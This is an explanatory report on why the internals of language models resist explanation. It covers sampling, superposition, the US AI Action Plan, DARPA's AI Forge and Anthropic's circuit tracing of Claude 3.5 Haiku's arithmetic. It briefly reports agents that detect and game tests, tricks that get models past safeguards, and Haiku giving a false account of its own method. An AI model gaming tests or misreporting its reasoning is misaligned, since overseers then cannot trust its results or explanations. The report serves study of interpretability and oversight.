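# Why AI developers cannot yet explain why a model produced a specific output, and what vendors can be required to justify

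## What a language model computes, and what it would mean to explain one output

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, as do products that businesses and public agencies use to summarise files, draft letters and recommend decisions. Governments and courts ask the vendors and users of these products for reasons, records and justifications. But developers often cannot say why a model gave one answer and not another, as the US government acknowledged in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, opens the home page of its research on the inside of models, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

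A developer can inspect every number inside its own model but lacks a way to get from those numbers to the reason for a specific output. This gap is easiest to see by following a single answer through the model.

### From a prompt to the next word

The input to a model usually includes the user's question, the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), earlier conversation and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched. A program called a tokenizer splits all of this into tokens and replaces each with an ID number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run.

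The model then turns each token into a row of numbers, which it transforms through many layers of multiplication and addition. These calculations use weights, which are numbers fixed during training and are the same for every user and prompt. They produce activations, which are temporary numbers computed for one particular input. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so by the last layer the activations at the final position reflect the whole prompt.

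From those final activations the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the answer so far ends in "Recommendation:" and only two continuations are possible, "approve" and "deny". A real model has thousands of activations at each position; let this one have two, with values 1.0 and 0.5. The model also holds a pair of weights for each candidate word, say 1.6 and 1.0 for "approve" and 1.2 and 1.4 for "deny". It multiplies and adds:

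- approve: 1.6 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.1
- deny: 1.2 × 1.0 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.9

A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Here "approve" scores 2.1 and "deny" scores 1.9. Since e^2.1 is about 8.17 and e^1.9 is about 6.69, "approve" gets 8.17 / 14.86, or 55%, and "deny" gets 45%. With two candidates, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0.2 always gives 55% and 45%, while a gap of 2 would give 88% and 12%.

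The software then picks a word at random in those proportions. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "approve" if the number is below 0.55 and "deny" otherwise. It adds that word to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token.

If the random draw was 0.71 and the model wrote "deny", that draw is part of the reason it did. With the same prompt, weights and scores, the model would write "approve" more often than not.

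### Taking the chance out

Operators can partly control this with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap in the example doubles and the odds become about 60 to 40, and at 2 they are 52.5 to 47.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring word approaches 100%. Most software picks that word without a draw when the temperature is set to zero.

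The draw can also be repeated, because computers generate "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that a run with the same weights, input, settings, seed and numerical environment produces the same text again. This helps anyone who has to replay a decision, but it doesn't give the applicant a reason for it, because a draw of 0.71 has nothing to do with the merits of the case, even if it can be repeated.

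Deployed services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They diverged because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is processing. When the team rewrote the relevant operations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the model slower. A test batch that took 26 seconds on standard software took 42 seconds on the team's improved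 version.

Small rounding differences can flip a model's decision. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals court cases on which the judges had split. Each case was reduced to a five-paragraph question with two possible winners, and each model answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 changed its winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models are now old and the questions were deliberately hard, but a newer model, Luna, was also inconsistent. In a spot check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), it graded the same 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71.

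### Why a complete log explains nothing

A complete log of the operations behind one output would be too long for anyone to read. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the standard rule that a model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, identifies these as one multiplication and one addition. The rule counts only the weights active for that token, since some designs switch parts of the network off, and it leaves out a comparatively small amount of work for attention. A model with 70 billion active weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token. At one log entry per second, a person would need about 4,400 years to read the log for a single token. A file of 3,000 tokens with an answer of 300 would produce about 460 trillion entries.

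The bigger problem is that even a short log does not explain the output. The log of the two-word example above has six entries, four multiplications and two additions, and takes a few seconds to read. It shows that "approve" scored higher because 1.6 × 1.0 is more than 1.2 × 1.0, but not what the first activation represents or why training led to a value of 1.6 rather than 0.6. A reader could check every line and still not know what about the applicant led to the score.

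Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that a log of a network's computation is not compact enough to provide understanding. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three short rules will never lose. Knowing those rules gives a person an understanding of the game that a list of all possible games does not. Nobody has found such a set of rules for Go, although researchers can inspect every weight in a trained network that plays it superbly. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that no short description exists for networks with broad abilities, because most of what such a network has learned is miscellaneous facts about a complicated world.

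That argument is about understanding a whole network, but a person who asks about one output wants much less. "The model treated an old bank balance as the current one" would be a good explanation of a wrong refusal, whatever else the network contains, but it is hard to find out whether such an explanation is true.

### Parts without labels

In ordinary benefits software, a programmer writes a line that compares a variable called "savings" with a variable called "limit", and an auditor can read it. Nobody writes the corresponding part of an LLM. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the right next token in some piece of text a little more probable, and keeps whatever arrangement of weights results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, puts it this way: "We specify how models learn,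 but not what they learn." *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, uses the common metaphor that people grow these systems more than they build them.

Many neurons, the individual units whose activations make up each layer, respond to several things that seem unrelated, and a single concept can involve many neurons. This makes it hard to label neurons and read a log of their activations, as we could if one neuron responded to "savings" and another to "over the limit". The leading explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which researchers at Anthropic and Harvard worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). According to the hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern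 across several neurons, and letting the patterns overlap.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Suppose "savings" is the pattern (1, 0), meaning that the first neuron has the value 1 and the second 0. "Tenancy" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "missed appointment" is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. Later parts of the network test for a concept by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adding the results. When only "savings" is present, the test for "savings" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If the network then sets negative results to zero, a standard operation in these models, only the result for "savings" remains above zero. Someone looking at the first neuron alone would learn little, because all three concepts change its value.

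When all three concepts are present at once, their patterns add up to (0, 0), and none of them can be recovered. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in text, where few sentences are about both tenancies and volcanoes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, infers that rare concepts are the natural candidates for overlapping storage, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need their own directions with less overlap.

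It is unsettled how far large models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons for each concept to have its own, because the directions that represent concepts may not line up with individual neurons. Some researchers, including Arora, Wu and colleagues in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also think that single neurons are more informative than the field has assumed.

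Researchers have to find the meaningful parts of a model's computation before they can use them to explain anything. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to represent one concept, and they use additional software to search for features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from October 2023, reported that artificially activating a feature changed a model's behaviour in predictable ways, which is decent evidence that the feature was more than a coincidence. According to the same article, researchers can adjust how many features they look for, with more features giving a finer picture, so the list of parts is partly their choice. A network can also rely on concepts that people have no word for, as Barez and colleagues note.

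### Five things "explain this output" can mean

A hypothetical benefits office uses an LLM to summarise applications and recommend decisions. The scheme is open to people with savings under £10,000 on the day they apply. One applicant's file contains an application form from September, bank statements showing £11,200 in March and £7,900 in September, and a caseworker's note about a missed appointment. The model writes a one-page summary that gives the savings as £11,200, and it recommends refusal. The applicant asks for an explanation, which could mean at least five different things. The office could provide some of these the same day but may never be able to provide others.

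**A record of the run** is a log of what went into and out of the system: the model version, the system prompt, the documents, the settings, any calls to other software, and the text that came back. It can solve a case without any analysis of the neural network. If the log shows that the search tool fetched only the March statement, the fault lies with the search tool. For an exact replay, Hydari and Iqbal also include the assembled input, the outputs of any retrieval or tools, the state of the random number generator, and the version of the software that turns the model's text into actions. However, a seed cannot reproduce conditions on a vendor's shared servers, for the reasons that Thinking Machines found. A record is the easiest of the five to check, since someone can run the logged input again and compare the results. But if both statements reached the model, the record cannot explain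 why the summary used the wrong one.

**A behavioural explanation** describes how the output changes when parts of the input change. The office removes the note about the missed appointment and runs the file again. It then removes the March statement, or changes the applicant's name. An agency can do this without the vendor's help because it only needs the model's inputs and outputs.

This test takes more work than it sounds, because the model's output varies by chance. If the model recommends approval in 55% of runs, as in the worked example, two runs of the *unaltered* file will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%). An official who deletes the note and sees the recommendation flip therefore can't tell whether the deletion caused it. If deleting the note raised the approval rate to 65%, the official would need nearly 400 runs of each version, by a standard calculation,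 to have a good chance of detecting the change.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this kind of work on material close to the example. Rickman took 617 care records from a London local authority, swapped the person's gender in a copy of each, and compared the summaries that different models wrote. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences, but Google's Gemma did. For example, Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 in a man's summary but mentioned "health complications" in the matching summary for a woman. An official who saw only the summary could not have noticed the difference. The two models were of similar size and date, so finding no significant differences in one product is weak evidence about another.

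Averages can also hide inconsistent decisions in individual cases. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested whether models make the same decision about a monetary remedy when a complaint's facts stay the same but its writing style changes. Differences between social groups were under half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. Such a system could pass a test for group bias and still give a particular person a different decision because of how they worded their complaint.

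Clear rules seem to make models less sensitive to emotional wording. In the immigration cases in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models applied numerical tests, such as an income threshold or a one-year filing deadline, to stories with more or less emotional wording. The wording shifted outcomes by 0.8% overall and had no effect on six of the models. A savings limit is the same type of rule, which is some reason to expect the tone of an applicant's letter to matter little. It does not prevent the model from using the wrong balance.

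A **mechanistic explanation** is an account of which internal computations led to the output. For the refusal, the account might be that attention carried the figure from the March statement to the point where the summary states the savings, a feature for "exceeds the limit" became active, and that feature raised the score of "refuse". Researchers can test this by suppressing the supposed feature (ablation) and checking whether the score falls. The test requires access to the model's weights and activations, which a benefits office using the model through a vendor's website does not have.

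Barez and colleagues report that most current methods trace the computation behind one specific token, and that summarising the computation behind a long passage remains difficult. In the example, "refuse" follows almost automatically once the summary gives the balance as £11,200. A perfectly accurate trace of "refuse" would lead back to the model's own summary and stop there. The mistake happened a few hundred tokens earlier, when the model wrote one balance instead of the other, so someone has to know to trace the balance rather than the refusal.

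**A self-explanation** is the reasons a model gives for its own output. The official types "Why did you recommend refusal?" and gets a fluent paragraph about savings above the limit. Asking is easy, and most people would try it first. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that worked from written rules, could display the rule it had just applied. An LLM has no such rule to display, and it produces its explanation as it does any other text, by sampling one token after another. The explanation may match what happened, or it may only resemble what people write about refused applications. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. Barez and colleagues conclude that special access by models to their own workings is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

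**A justification** consists of reasons and evidence that the output is right, which a person can check without knowing how the model produced it. In this case, it is the text of the savings rule and the bank statement for the relevant date. Checking them takes two minutes and shows that the refusal was unjustified, because the September balance is £7,900. No other item on the list would have settled the applicant's case so quickly, so a justification is probably the first thing to ask for when a decision falls under a clear rule and the documents are on file.

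It works less well where the rule leaves room for judgement. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model, given the same question, had found for opposite sides. None of the legal analysis was unsound. The answers differed in the weight they gave each argument, so a respectable justification was available for either side. They compare this with James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a hard child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. A competent lawyer could perhaps have written a sound opinion for either parent, but it would not have revealed that a coin toss decided the case.

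## The AI Action Plan's statement that frontier systems are poorly understood

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. Most of it is about building and selling American AI faster, through lighter regulation, more data centres and more exports. The admission about unexplained outputs comes in a short section headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", which makes four claims in a row:

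- People understand the inner workings of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems poorly.
- Technologists know in general how LLMs work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".
- Without such explanations, people may struggle to know in advance how any particular system will behave.
- Unpredictability can in turn make advanced AI hard to use in defence, national security and other work where lives are at stake.

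The White House cited no evidence for these claims, though it footnoted laws and executive orders elsewhere in the plan. It then recommended three actions.

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk research, should lead a technology programme on interpretability, control (keeping a system to what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). Its partners are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models.
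- The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending, should give priority to the same three subjects. The White House's own Office of Science and Technology Policy leads the work on that plan.
- The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should organise a hackathon in which American academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

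None of these actions requires a vendor to explain anything. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House proposed a condition for LLM vendors who want federal contracts, but it concerns ideological bias, the subject of an executive order President Trump signed the same day. The White House also wrote that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces. It evidently saw the lack of explanations as a research problem to work on while adoption went ahead.

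### How much the sentence concedes

The plan's phrase "often cannot" allows that some outputs can be explained. By July 2025, researchers had traced some short outputs through a model's internals, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when adding two numbers. The White House did not estimate how often such explanations succeed, and it is hard to see how it could have, since researchers attempt them on only a tiny share of the text that models produce.

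The sentence is also about mechanism, since it comes straight after the remark about inner workings. The applicant in the benefits example could still ask for records, behavioural tests and justifications. A vendor who cited the Action Plan as the reason for refusing to hand over logs would be misusing it.

### Where the view came from

Researchers had been making this argument to the government for months. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments while it prepared the plan, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. In one submission, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) made much the same argument as the plan. They called current AI systems black boxes and wrote that "unpredictable weaknesses and errors" keep people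 from using them effectively. This view was common in the field, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the submission influenced the plan.

Bau and colleagues complained that most American companies let outsiders send prompts to their models but not inspect the calculations. They wrote that research on the internals of "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no comparable access to its own models. They proposed a technical standard that would let researchers run analysis code on secure machines holding the model and see its activations, without the company handing over its weights. They also asked for a working group on such standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI. The three actions in the plan's interpretability section fund and coordinate research,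 but do not include that working group or any access requirement.

The submission is more confident than the evidence allows. Its four authors wrote that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", whereas Lillicrap and Kording suspected that no compact description of a broadly capable network exists. At least two of the four also stood to gain from interpretability funding. Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, the research facility that the submission proposed as a model and asked the government to fund, and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. Still, people with less to gain describe the problem in similar terms.

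In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers do not know at any precise level why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He linked this lack of understanding to unpredictability, as the White House did three months later, and argued that it kept AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work.

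Yet Amodei opposed a legal duty to examine models' internals, at least for now. He wrote that the methods were so immature that it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic would benefit from a light rule, and he said it hoped to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions. Still, the objection is serious for anyone drafting a contract or a statute, because a duty to "explain the output" has little force if nobody can say what would satisfy it.

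### Anthropic's target for 2027

In his essay, Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, a use he compared to an MRI scan. He separately announced a company goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Neither is a promise to explain individual outputs. The problems he meant are faults of a whole model, such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness that lets users get around its safeguards. Suppose a scan showed that the benefits office's model tends to use the first balance it reads. The office would have good reason to stop using the model for savings checks, but it still wouldn't know whether that tendency caused this applicant's refusal, since the model may have picked the wrong figure for some other reason.

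The deadline is now close. In a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Evidence from these methods appears in all its recent system cards, the documents that developers publish on a model's tests and known risks. This shows that Anthropic uses the methods regularly, but not that they detect *most* problems, which was the target. Showing that would require knowing how many problems the methods miss, for example by planting faults in models and counting how many investigators find. Amodei described one such exercise, in which several teams worked out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model and some made good use of interpretability tools, but one planted flaw is little evidence that the methods would detect most flaws.

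Anthropic did not report on the 2027 goal in the update. It retired the current form of the broader alignment goal under which it had discussed interpretability, and said it was reconsidering which goals are most useful. None of the dated targets left on its roadmap is about interpretability. Anthropic may still hold to the 2027 goal internally, but outsiders have no published measure for judging whether it succeeds.

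### What the agencies have done since

The DARPA programme, called AI Forge, exists, though it started slowly. DARPA and NSF developed it with CAISI, and held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It launched publicly on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the Action Plan, when DARPA's *AI Forge* announcement (2026) invited universities to describe what they could contribute. DARPA says nearly 130 universities responded.

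In August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The nonprofit Riverside Research collects the universities' proposals, and a governing council chooses among them after a pitch day. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million. Each winning team has twelve months, so even one that began work in September 2026 would not finish before September 2027.

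So far, the research agenda is more informative than the funding. DARPA's *AI Forge* report (2026) lists fifteen challenges, five of them on interpretability, and states that "Interpretability methods do not currently scale" because each explanation takes custom work by experts. DARPA warns that automating this work could produce fluent explanations that don't match what the model did, leading people to trust the model too much.

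It also defines interpretability more broadly than research on internals. One challenge is to find the cause of a failure that emerges only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals, and to keep verifiable records so that someone can assign responsibility. Another is to explain why an agent, a system that plans, uses tools and updates its own memory, took a sequence of actions, rather than why a model produced a token. For the military, at least, an explanation includes records and behavioural tests, and an account of the neural network alone would not be enough.

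CAISI's most visible work since the plan has been testing models. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), CAISI has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities with the UK's AI Security Institute. These evaluations fall under a neighbouring section of the Action Plan, on measuring performance and reliability. They can show that a model fails at a task without showing why. The Wilson Center found no public evidence yet of how agencies use the results when they buy or deploy AI.

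The National AI R&D Strategic Plan appears not to have been published. The briefing paper for the House Science Committee research subcommittee's meeting on 14 January 2026 mentioned only a request for public input from April 2025, before the Action Plan came out. Interpretability does appear in the national security technology strategy of August 2026. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reports that the strategy names "interpretability and control" among twelve subfields of AI and autonomy, but the listing comes with no budget or deadline.

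The January hearing also suggests that interpretability is a low priority. The House Science Committee's paper covers the interpretability programme in a single sentence. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to the Wilson Center, he reduced the Action Plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

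The hackathon's status is unclear. The Wilson Center reviewed all 103 recommendations in the plan and, as of 27 August 2026, counted 7 as completed, 54 as partly implemented, 9 as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public information. It does not discuss the hackathon in its written account.

### Does poor understanding make a system unpredictable?

Medicine is a counterexample to the White House's reasoning that people who can't explain a system's outputs will struggle to predict them. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970 because patients who took it improved. Pharmacologists still debate how it works, but doctors can predict fairly well what it will do across a group of patients, including the harm it does at too high a dose.

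The same approach works on software. Suppose the benefits office runs its model on 3,000 randomly chosen past applications for which it knows the right answer. If the model gets every one right, the office can be 95% confident, without looking inside the network, that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (a standard rule is to divide 3 by the number of error-free trials).

Bau and colleagues used medicine to argue the opposite. They pointed out that the leading drug companies develop new medicines from detailed knowledge of genes and chemistry, not by guessing. But that knowledge is needed to invent a drug, and a regulator can still rely on a trial to decide whether patients should take it. Similarly, understanding how models work would help developers build better ones, even if buyers could rely on tests alone.

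A better objection to the comparison is that a drug trial covers a defined use, testing a fixed compound at stated doses for a named condition in a certain kind of patient. The office's figure of 1 in 1,000 likewise holds only if future applications resemble past ones and the vendor does not change the model. A general-purpose LLM, however, accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible inputs of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but no test set could cover even the sensible ones. A model's behaviour on tested inputs is a guide to its behaviour on other inputs only if the two sets are alike in the ways that affect its output, and it is hard to tell which differences matter without knowing how the model works.

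Some users also look for inputs that cause failures. Amodei noted that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model past its safeguards, and that developers discover each one only in practice. Unlike a drug such as lithium, a capable agent can also learn that it is being tested and game the test, which is one reason DARPA gives for saying that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance.

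The White House's inference that unexplained outputs make a model hard to predict is strong for a military agent facing an enemy in unfamiliar conditions, and weaker for a model that reads one type of form and checks one savings limit. Similarly, doctors have less evidence to rely on when they prescribe an approved drug for a condition its trials did not cover. An agency that cannot get explanations can gain some predictability by restricting the model to one task, testing it on that task, and repeating the tests whenever the vendor updates it. Even then, the agency needs to monitor the model, because applicants can attach letters containing any text.

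Better understanding might not make a model's output fully predictable either. In the worked example of "approve" and "deny", someone who understood every step could still predict only a 55% chance of approval, because the software draws the word at random.

Prediction also leaves the refused applicant's question unanswered. An error rate below 1 in 1,000 may be a good reason for the office to use the model, but someone still has to check her file to find out whether her refusal is one of the errors.

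## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers

Four months before the White House released the Action Plan, Anthropic published the fullest attempt so far to explain single outputs of a commercial model. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight version of Claude from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to arithmetic, geography, poetry and other short tasks. Each explanation is mechanistic and is presented as an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output token and the links between them.

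### A more readable copy of the neurons

In each layer of Haiku, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each position. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output from the same input. The transcoder is made of features, which are easier to label than neurons. Each feature multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and stays at zero unless the total passes a threshold.

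Training makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

total = (neurons' output − transcoder's output)² + penalty for active features

The first term makes the copy accurate. The second keeps most features at zero for any given token, which makes each feature more likely to represent something a person can name. The second term also limits accuracy, because a transcoder with more active features could copy the neurons more closely. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with zero for a perfect copy.

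An ordinary transcoder copies one layer. A model often carries the same concept through many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer tends to find it again every time, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in the first layer.

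The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may represent the model less accurately. In the single-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the real model does the same, the cross-layer graph does not show this.

Replacing a model's neurons with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". The team tested the replacement for an 18-layer research model, not Haiku, on varied text. Its most probable next token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. The test was harder than ordinary text because it left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The research model's transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, roughly half that of Haiku's, so it would be unsafe to assume that Haiku's replacement model does any better.

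The copy was wrong half the time, which made it a poor basis for explaining a particular output, so the team made two corrections for each prompt. First, they froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values from the real run. They did the same with the factors that rescale activations between layers. Second, wherever the transcoder's output differed from the neurons', they added the difference back as an error term. If the neurons produced 5.0 and the transcoder produced 4.1, the error term is 0.9.

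The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy works the same way inside. The error terms are also unlabeled, so they show that the transcoder missed something but not what it missed.

### From features to a graph

Once attention is frozen, the effect of one feature on a later one is a single multiplication:

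A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target feature t. The weight is the sum of all the direct routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention, so it is fixed for this prompt but can differ for another.

For example, in an addition problem, the features "first number ends in 6" and "second number ends in 9" both connect to a target feature, "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The first has an activation of 2.0 and a connection weight of 0.8, and the second has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.6. The target has a threshold of 2.0. These activations, weights and the threshold are invented for illustration.

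- link from "ends in 6": 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6
- link from "ends in 9": 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9
- total reaching the target: 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5

The total is above 2.0, so the target feature becomes active. Neither link would be enough alone, so it responds only to the combination. The graph also shows that the two sources contributed 64% and 36%.

A full graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the ones that matter least. For each node, it converts the incoming links into shares that add up to 100%. It then measures a node's influence on the output by multiplying the shares along each path between them and adding up the results. If the target above had a 50% share in the output, the influence of "ends in 6" through that path would be 32% (0.64 × 0.5). With the team's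 usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and keeps those responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers label the features by reading passages in which each one is active, then group features that do the same job. For example, on a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed. The simplified diagrams in both papers therefore depend partly on human judgement.

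The last step is to test the graph on Haiku itself. Researchers suppress a group of features, usually by setting them to the negative of their original values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. This step matters most because the graph describes the corrected copy and is only a hypothesis about Haiku.

Part of the suppression test is almost certain to succeed. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. If researchers suppress A, B falls almost automatically, because they calculated the link between A and B from the same weights and kept attention frozen. Only the effects on C and on the output are real evidence. The team also tried suppressing features over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which makes the results look somewhat stronger than a randomly chosen range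 would.

### How 36 + 59 became 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Addition suits this research because researchers can check what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing from examples. Haiku answers these sums correctly.

Ameisen and colleagues found two main parallel routes from the prompt to the answer. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The two results then combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

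The feature for the pair of digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Some step like it is necessary because a feature that only adds up its inputs and activates above a threshold can't detect a particular sum directly. Suppose such a feature were active whenever two numbers add up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's total, so 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the totals for the first two pairs both pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

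Suppressing features in Haiku mostly confirmed the two routes. When the team suppressed the last-digit features for either number, the whole last-digit route weakened, but the size estimate stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size estimate and left the last-digit route mostly intact.

Suppressing "ends in 6" made Haiku confidently answer 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. One possible reason is that suppression gave the features negative values, which they never have in normal use. The experiment is good evidence that the routes are separate, but not that anyone can predict exactly what happens inside each one.

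Evidence from very different text also supports the label on the digit-pair feature. The feature was active in a list of academic citations, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for its "9 plus 9" counterpart, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature seems to do addition wherever the task requires it, even where no plus sign appears.

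Labels are less certain outside arithmetic. Before Ameisen and colleagues checked all 10,000 sums, they labelled features by looking only at passages in which the features were active, and they made many mistakes. For example, they thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature such as "exceeds the savings limit" in the benefits example, so a similar mistake would be harder to catch.

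Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the 95 in that conversation too and found the same features and two parallel routes as before, with no sign of the method Haiku described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a false account of how it got there, although one sum does not show how often self-explanations are wrong.

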